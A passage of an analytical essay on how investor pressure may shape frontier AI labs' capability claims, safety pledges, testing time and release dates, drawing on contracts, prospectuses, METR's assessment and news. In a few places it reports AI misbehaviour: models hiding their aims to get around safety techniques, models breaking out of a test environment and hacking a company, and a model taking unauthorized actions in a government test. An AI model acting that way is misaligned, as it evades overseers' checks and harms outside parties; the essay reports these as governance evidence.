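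Short-term investors tended to buy shares in companies that talked a lot about AI, while long-term institutional investors identified the exaggeration and sold. The reward for an inflated claim therefore depends partly on who owns the shares. A company that sells shares before the price falls back can keep the money it raised. The study's main weakness is that it relies on a constructed score to separate exaggeration from honest ambition. Companies that use AI may also behave differently from those that develop it.

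*How to Disclose?* (2026) found that crowdfunding projects that disclosed their use of AI raised less money. The paper combines data from a crowdfunding site with experiments in which participants judged different versions of a disclosure. Clear and authentic-sounding explanations reduced the penalty, while a very positive emotional tone increased it. The projects were early-stage creative ventures, whose backers may object to AI for reasons that wouldn't bother someone buying shares in an AI lab. The experiments also tested disclosures about the use of AI, not about its dangers.

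Investor pressure can also make a forecast too low. Most of the finance chiefs whom Graham and colleagues interviewed steered analysts toward a figure below the company's internal target so that the company could beat it. This tactic makes sense when the company will report the true number within three months. It makes much less sense for distant predictions like those Pollock and Williams studied, which failed with almost no consequences. Accurate short-term forecasts therefore wouldn't show that a lab's longer-term claims were free of investor influence.

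### Model releases and AI incidents

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* examines share prices around 29 frontier model releases (2026) by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Shares that were highly exposed to AI did better than less exposed shares in the few days around the releases. Investors therefore seem to treat new models as good news for the AI industry, which could give labs a reason to release them. But the study doesn't show why the labs chose those dates, and other news at the time could also have moved the shares.

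Measured market reactions to AI releases can depend heavily on which releases researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares market movements around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, whose developers control access. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When the study included all its releases, the difference in the S&P 500 shrank to about zero, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that investors prefer closed models.

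*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings companies had in force when each incident began and with their next filings. The filings covered failures of AI systems far more often than harms to society. Companies seemed to add what they had left out only where someone could hold them to account. The study did not examine share prices, so it can't show whether investors ignored the undisclosed incidents or whether those incidents would have cost them nothing.

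None of these studies isolates the effect of investor pressure on frontier labs, and none tests how investors respond when a lab reveals a safety problem or increases its safety spending. An experiment could give investors two descriptions of the same lab that differ only in one safety disclosure, then ask what they would pay for its shares. This would be cheap to run, but investors' answers might not match what they would do with billions of dollars.

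### From injured workers to harm from AI

When a worker is hurt, the employer soon pays for part of the damage through lost working time, higher insurance premiums and lawsuits. Cohn and Wardlaw very roughly estimate the cost to a company at $99,000 per injury. Harm from an AI model may appear much later and fall on people with no connection to the lab. If companies under pressure neglect worker injuries despite these costs, they may be more willing to neglect harm that they won't soon pay for.

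Caskey and Ozel found that earnings pressure was less strongly linked to injuries where injuries cost the company more. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for injury insurance. Companies that depended on government contracts also had fewer injuries, since a bad safety record could lose them the next contract.

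Studies also link earnings pressure to pollution, which mostly harms outsiders. A 2022 study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that American companies released 15% more toxic material when they just met or narrowly beat forecasts than when they missed them or beat them by a wide margin. Chinese state-owned companies under earnings pressure also emitted more toxic gas. These studies resemble the AI case more closely than the injury studies do, but a rush of orders could again explain the results, because a busy factory pollutes more.

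Other differences could make frontier labs more careful. Journalists, governments and rival researchers watch them much more closely than they watch most warehouses, and a well-publicized accident could drive away customers within days. Until recently, the labs that depended on private investors had no quarterly profit forecasts to meet. We therefore can't assume that the 12% difference in injuries has an equivalent in AI, or that any such effect would be larger.

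The rate of common accidents is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed cost-cutting, including a decision not to replace a worn valve, according to Cohn and Wardlaw. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of ordinary injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it reduced everyday failures, such as offensive answers or leaked personal data, and concluded that it had also reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

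## What contracts and prospectuses show about capability claims

Studies of mines, warehouses and drug companies can only suggest how a frontier lab might behave. The labs' own contracts and prospectuses are more direct evidence, because the statements in them about what AI can do may determine who gets paid and who can sue.

### A clause that put a price on AGI

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. The arrangement covered only what OpenAI developed before it reached AGI. OpenAI needed money for compute, but it didn't want an investor to hold commercial rights to the most powerful system it might build. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this condition through OpenAI's announcements until it disappeared in April 2026.

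OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition was too vague for a contract, because OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued for years about which work counts and how to compare people with machines. According to a report in *The Information* that Willison quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

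Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor substitute for it. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and was not thought to have built AGI. A highly capable system might earn much less if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply. The reported wording also required only the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about how much a system would earn. The definition did protect Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full.

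The clause may have discouraged OpenAI from describing its progress. *Wired* reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had held back a research paper on levels of AI capability, partly because the paper could complicate negotiations with Microsoft. OpenAI denied that this was the reason.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner, but it would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods only until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. If OpenAI had annual revenue of $30 billion and paid Microsoft 20%, for example, this would save it $6 billion a year. The terms therefore gave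 OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object, while the panel prevented either company from deciding alone.

Six months later, the companies dropped the test. OpenAI had never declared AGI under the contract. It now owes Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

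This history suggests that investors don't always reward bolder claims, because OpenAI's largest investor would have lost money if OpenAI had claimed to have reached AGI. Both companies apparently wanted fixed dates and a cap rather than payments that depended on how AGI was defined.

### SoftBank's condition

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, including $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures $40B in Historic Funding Round* (2025), OpenAI could receive up to $10 billion less if it did not restructure as a fully for-profit company by the end of the year. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and investors could earn only a limited profit from it.

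OpenAI reorganized the business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment that December. This is unusually clear evidence of investors influencing a lab, because it can be tied to a specific date and sum of money. But OpenAI had already wanted to restructure, and investors did not get everything they might have liked. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

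SoftBank's reported condition concerned who would own future profits and did not require a model with any particular ability. It could still make capability claims more valuable, because a forecast of enormous profits is worth more to investors whose share of them is not capped. OpenAI expected revenue to grow from $12.7 billion in 2025 to $125 billion in 2029, or about 77% a year.

### Anthropic's case for growth

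Much of Anthropic's case to investors was its sales record. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which draws on the amended prospectus Anthropic filed on November 2, reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Customers who had been with the company a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

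These figures are better evidence than a forecast of AGI, because customers had paid for what the models could already do. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, which would have disappointed an investor who expected the earlier pace to continue.

Rising expectations also caused most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026. The company had raised money through notes and similar contracts that could turn into shares. As its valuation rose, the shares it would have to hand over became more valuable, and it had to record the increase, about $72 billion, as a loss. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

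Anthropic plans to stay ahead by having its models do more to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. It told investors that the models already write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It also presented this as a risk, because a model that pursued aims its developers did not intend could undermine the research meant to detect the problem.

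In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic added that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). But if the company expects to lose to its rivals without faster AI research, as Mowshowitz concludes, shareholders have paid partly for that speed, and slowing down later would break a promise to them. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

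### Compute bought years ahead

Anthropic reported on November 2 that its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It had left that total blank in October, and commentators' estimates differed widely. The headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gave $441 billion, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. The October filing also included about $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft.

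Rijo describes the commitments as covering the next two decades. If Anthropic paid them in equal parts over 20 years, they would cost about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Over 10 years, they would cost $90 billion a year, more than all of that revenue. The real payments will not be equal, but Anthropic has to keep growing to afford them comfortably over either period.

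A fixed cost makes a disappointing year more dangerous. Suppose a lab earns $100, owes $60 for compute and spends $25 on everything else, for a profit of $15. If revenue falls by 30%, the lab earns $70, still spends $85 and loses $15. If it could cut its compute bill by 30% too, it would spend $67 and make a $3 profit. A lab that can't cut the bill has a much stronger reason to launch something that brings customers back.

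Long-term contracts turn a promise of growth into a requirement, as in van Lente and Rip's account of membrane technology. Suppliers will send bills whether or not investors complain. Anthropic could ease the burden by renegotiating its contracts or, if they allow it, reselling compute.

The commitments could also be a sensible response to customer demand, since a lab that commits to buying too little compute can lose money too. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations and to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts.

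Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute, so they can gain from its growth as both investors and suppliers. They have little formal power over it, however, because Anthropic created a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its strategic business partners.

### Who controls Anthropic

Other shareholders have little control either, because the founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body.

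The share price can still influence the people who do decide. In Stein's model, that influence grows with the fraction of their shares they sell at today's price. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), existing stockholders planned to sell only about 24 million (3%) of the 825 million shares on offer. By this measure, insiders had little to gain from a high price on the first day. But the company was selling the other 97%, and insiders could sell more later.

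### Warnings that protect the company

Anthropic spent about 94 pages of its prospectus on risks, according to Nolan. It warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, which might make their behavior harder to measure. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

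The State of AI argues that such warnings deserve more weight in a prospectus than elsewhere. For years, talking about extinction did Anthropic little harm and helped it stand out as the careful lab, but a misleading statement in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit.

Legal liability encourages companies to disclose even unlikely dangers, but discourages them from exaggerating their achievements. A company that omits a serious danger may be sued if the danger materializes, while one that lists an unlikely danger risks very little. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include catastrophe even if they think it improbable. Anthropic's warnings are evidence that it considered the danger worth disclosing, but weak evidence of how likely it thought the danger was.

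### The threshold Anthropic told investors it had met

Anthropic made its most important capability claim in the section on risks. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as its baseline pace would produce in two. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

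*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done.

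Anthropic published this conclusion in the same November 10 amendment that first gave a price range for its shares, $70 to $78, and trading began nine days later. The timing looks convenient, but a company must disclose important facts before it sells shares, so an honest company that had just reached this conclusion would also have had to publish it then. Anthropic's admission about the past also has a legal explanation, since US courts have sometimes found risk warnings misleading for presenting something that had already happened as only a possibility.

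Anthropic could have publicized the claim more if it had meant it as an advertisement, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. One day earlier, Anthropic had published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the company said it did not consider this model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the expected pace of research. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

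METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had been examining the same question inside Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyze data.

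METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated a 1.9-fold speedup on a combined index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

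When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. Such tuning would resemble signal jamming if developers did it because investors judge them by the scores, but they could also be trying to impress customers.

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and judged that the public report had understated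 the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

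The August report is evidence that a lab doesn't always exaggerate its progress when it wants money. Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares, having submitted its draft prospectus in June, but it made its progress sound slower than its private figures suggested. It may have been cautious about uncertain data, but it also had a reason to avoid crossing the threshold, because its policy called for additional security and testing once it did. Investor pressure could therefore lead a lab to exaggerate its progress to attract money, or to understate it to avoid costs before a share sale.

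Outsiders can't fully check either document. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That explanation is reasonable in a race between labs, but investors can see only METR's conclusion and some of the reasons for it.

### SpaceX and the right to sue

SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, owns both xAI and a profitable satellite business. Investors can't tell from its single share price how much of the company's value depends on xAI's promises.

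The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half of what the company was asking, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Index funds had to buy the shares within 10 trading days whatever their managers thought of them, which weakens the link between a company's claims and the money invested in it.

Critics also complained about what SpaceX had left out. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*. Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* reported that SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, warned potential shareholders about an inflated valuation and poor transparency. These objections do not establish that SpaceX broke the law.

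SpaceX has made such complaints harder to pursue. Its rules send shareholder disputes to arbitration or a Texas business court and prohibit class actions, in which many investors sue together, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers expect challenges to these rules. If fear of lawsuits keeps prospectuses careful, SpaceX should make bolder claims than Anthropic, but their businesses and chief executives are too different for a comparison to test this well. The rules also don't stop the SEC from bringing its own cases.

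### Which AI claims are illegal

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers private companies as well as listed ones. It forbids false statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if that makes another statement misleading. Investors who sue under this rule must show that the speaker misled investors knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused them a loss.

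The law is stricter about the documents a company files to sell shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a material error or omission in them without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Anthropic therefore faced more legal risk from a false claim in its prospectus than from the same claim in a private funding round.

Opinions and forecasts are harder to challenge. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A lab that predicts AGI by 2028 is therefore fairly safe from such a challenge if it believes the prediction and has reasonable grounds for it.

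US authorities have mostly pursued false claims about the present:

- In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data to make investment predictions, but it had not built the ability to do so.
- In June 2024, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, with deceiving investors about its customers, revenue and technology. According to the SEC, she raised at least $21 million.
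- In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed human help.
- In April 2025, the authorities charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. Saniger allegedly told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did it by hand.

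None of these companies was a frontier lab, and none of the cases depended on a prediction about AGI. Investigators could check each claim against something that already existed, such as a software system or a payroll. Companies therefore have a legal reason to exaggerate about the future instead of the present. Pollock and Williams also found that failed predictions had few consequences.

### Do promises and warnings both raise money?

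Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who has studied the hype around ChatGPT, and Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, who studies how fiction shapes technology, see claims about AGI and warnings about its dangers as parts of the same sales pitch. A machine powerful enough to destroy humanity could also make its owners very rich, so warnings about AGI may attract the same investors as promises about it.

In *Deep hype in artificial general intelligence* (2025), Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is sustained by "deep hype", a long period of overpromising about a technology whose definition is vague and whose feasibility is uncertain. Hype about a product usually weakens once customers try it, but nobody can try AGI. The Microsoft clause supports the point about vagueness. Within seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, went from a definition based on human work to one based on profit,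 then to a panel of experts, and finally to a contract that did not need a definition.

Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 also fits this view. Days after submitting its draft prospectus, it warned that AI might build its own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It supported a pause in development only if several well-funded labs in different countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). In the same publication, it reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. A Miami Herald commentator concluded that Anthropic's safety message coincided with its growth.

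But Anthropic had been giving similar warnings for years before it could sell shares to the public. If the warnings attracted investors, Anthropic should also have emphasized them in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played them down. Perhaps warnings appeal to venture capitalists and worry pension funds, which would explain both observations. The theory would then be harder to disprove without asking both groups.

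METR's assessment is a better test of at least one claim, that AI is speeding up AI research. METR had access to the data and found roughly a doubling on well-specified tasks, and it thought Anthropic's earlier public account had been too modest. If the claim were only a story for investors, METR should have found little acceleration. METR depended on Anthropic for access and used the company's own version of the index, but it could report whether the redactions mattered to its findings and was willing to criticize the company in public.

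A claim that helps a company raise money can also be true, and Bareis and Belsunces Gonçalves explain what a claim does for a company, not whether the evidence supports it. METR's result makes Anthropic's statement about faster progress credible, but it does not establish that AGI is close or that extinction is likely. It also concerns only one lab, so it isn't evidence for what OpenAI or xAI tell their investors.

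## What release records and safety policies show about pace

Labs announce their release dates, so anyone can see how quickly new models arrive. The public mostly learns why a lab chose a date, and whether it shortened testing to meet it, through leaks, resignations and the labs' own accounts.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model people could talk to aloud. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had given the team checking it for catastrophic risks about a week, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

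The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. Automation can speed up tests that a computer can score, but it helps less when experts need weeks to find new ways to misuse a model.

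The timing of OpenAI's releases fits competition better than fundraising as a motive. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference and about five months before its own next funding round. It released o3 about two weeks after announcing the SoftBank-led round, so it did not need the model to close that deal. In December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 won strong reviews, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. OpenAI was also talking to investors that month, but Altman's reported memo to staff was about improving ChatGPT to compete.

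Google DeepMind, which has no funding rounds of its own, also hurried. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation.

OpenAI's testing has since become broader, though not always earlier. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks, ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment. But OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", so any danger from the company's own use of the model had begun before that testing ended.

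### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The day before it released o3, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangers to test for and how to respond. A new clause let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

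The clause has a reasonable basis, since refusing to give dangerous instructions makes less difference if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. But if every lab has such a clause, one lab's carelessness allows all the others to relax their safeguards.

Anthropic's policy had a similar clause from the start. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

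### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause its development and release.

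Anthropic revised the details several times. On May 14, 2025, it decided that its next security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, not from theft. That may be correct, but when a lab relaxes a requirement just before the requirement takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether the lab has improved its analysis or missed its target.

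Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the commitment to pause. The policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, for example, became a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It introduced a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

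Anthropic's main reason was that one careful lab can't make the world safe by pausing on its own. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also argued that the old policy had discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to pause. The new policy reduced that incentive but did not remove it.

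Williams and Freund assessed the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They first reacted negatively because they thought that without the commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. After studying the policy, they became more favorable, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep, and valued the risk reports, although Anthropic would still largely be judging itself. Williams and Freund thought the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

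They also argued that companies blaming a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* did ask for more regulation, arguing that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices were no longer enough.

The old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so the practical change is partly in where a lab starts. Suppose that two labs would each accept an expensive safeguard if the other did. Under the old policy, both start with the safeguard and keep it, because each would drop it only after establishing that its rival has nothing similar. Under the new one, each starts without the safeguard and adds it only on strong evidence that its rival has done so, which means both could wait forever.

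Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) gives two conditions under which the company would still delay its most capable models. The first is clear evidence that no rival will soon match them, in which case the delay would last as long as Anthropic kept a significant lead. The second is that all rivals at that level have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. It adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

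In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI speeding up research. The April policy uses the same threshold to define its most capable models. If that wording still applied, Anthropic would have had to delay only if it was clearly ahead or its rivals were clearly safer. Neither is easy to establish when the leading labs are a few months apart.

### February 2026

Anthropic changed its policy during an eventful month.

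| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI release new models on the same day |
| February 12 | Anthropic announces that it has raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion |
| February 24 | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to lift its limits on military use |
| February 26 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refuses |
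| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |

Anthropic dropped an expensive promise 12 days after announcing a huge funding round, which could suggest that investors influenced the decision. But investors had agreed to the round while the promise was still in force. If they had thought there was a 10% chance of a pause that would halve the company's value, they should have valued it about 5%, or $19 billion, lower. Perhaps they did, or perhaps, like Williams and Freund, they never expected a pause. Investors may also have known that the change was coming, and Anthropic would need to raise more money later.

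Government pressure may not explain the change to Anthropic's commitment to pause development. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which were separate from that commitment. Anthropic refused and lost the contract. A company trying to please the Pentagon would have dropped those restrictions. Still, Anthropic may have thought that a promise to stop development would make it look unreliable to any government.

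Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and the releases on February 5 show how close the race was. However, it already had serious rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Completely rewriting a safety policy also takes longer than a few weeks, so knowing when the company started would be more useful than knowing when it finished. Early drafts, board minutes and the information given to investors could help separate these explanations, but none is public.

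### Pledges at the other labs

The *AI Safety Index* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached set danger levels. Seven outside experts graded the companies, mostly using public documents and company answers up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

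Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views matter more for the grades than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

Google DeepMind and Meta changed their pledges even though their parent companies fund their AI work, so dependence on funding rounds can't be the whole explanation. Investor pressure could still have played a part, because those parent companies have shareholders. Competition affects all four labs, and some may also have copied Anthropic, as Williams and Freund feared, or concluded separately that their old promises were unworkable.

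### Models that labs held back

Labs have also released models later than they could have. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months because it worried about misuse. Anthropic says it had an early version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It opened Claude to the public only in March 2023, after ChatGPT's success. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a downloadable model, saying it needed to run more safety tests, and released the model in August.

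Anthropic's Mythos is a more important case because the model was worth much more. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. The model could write working attacks without human help, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. It waited until June to release a related model with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public.

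Anthropic lost two months of public sales by holding back Mythos, but the delay also attracted attention and gave large companies a reason to work with Anthropic. OpenAI's critics had similarly dismissed its caution over GPT-2 as publicity. These benefits do not make the dangers less real, but because investors may also gain from a delay, it is weak evidence that a lab is resisting them.

### Delays that a government imposed

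Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access, citing national security. The June 12 order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored access to them on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of the government's new approach to AI models. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

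Any measure of a lab's caution based on release dates should exclude these 19 days, because Anthropic had decided that Fable 5 was ready and the government overruled it. The order came in the same month that Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, so someone who saw only the dates might wrongly conclude that the company had slowed down as it prepared to sell shares.

Later decisions are harder to classify. A lab that has lost its best product for almost three weeks has a financial reason to seem careful before the next release, so some of the caution labs showed in the autumn may have been meant to avoid another order.

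### Training pauses and a letter from staff

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some training that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some aspects of training for two weeks, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

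Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which would have been a bad moment to announce a delay if investors punished every one. But ignoring a publicized security failure might have worried investors more. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down so much that customers left.

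On July 28, employees of several labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. A copy of the signatory list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three-quarters worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, the two labs that depended most directly on private investors. Many probably owned shares and so had some financial reason not to sign.

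Signing was less risky because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously. The letter asked for a common mechanism that would let a lab slow down without losing ground to its rivals, so the signatures don't show how many employees wanted their own company to slow down alone.

### Amodei's case for common limits

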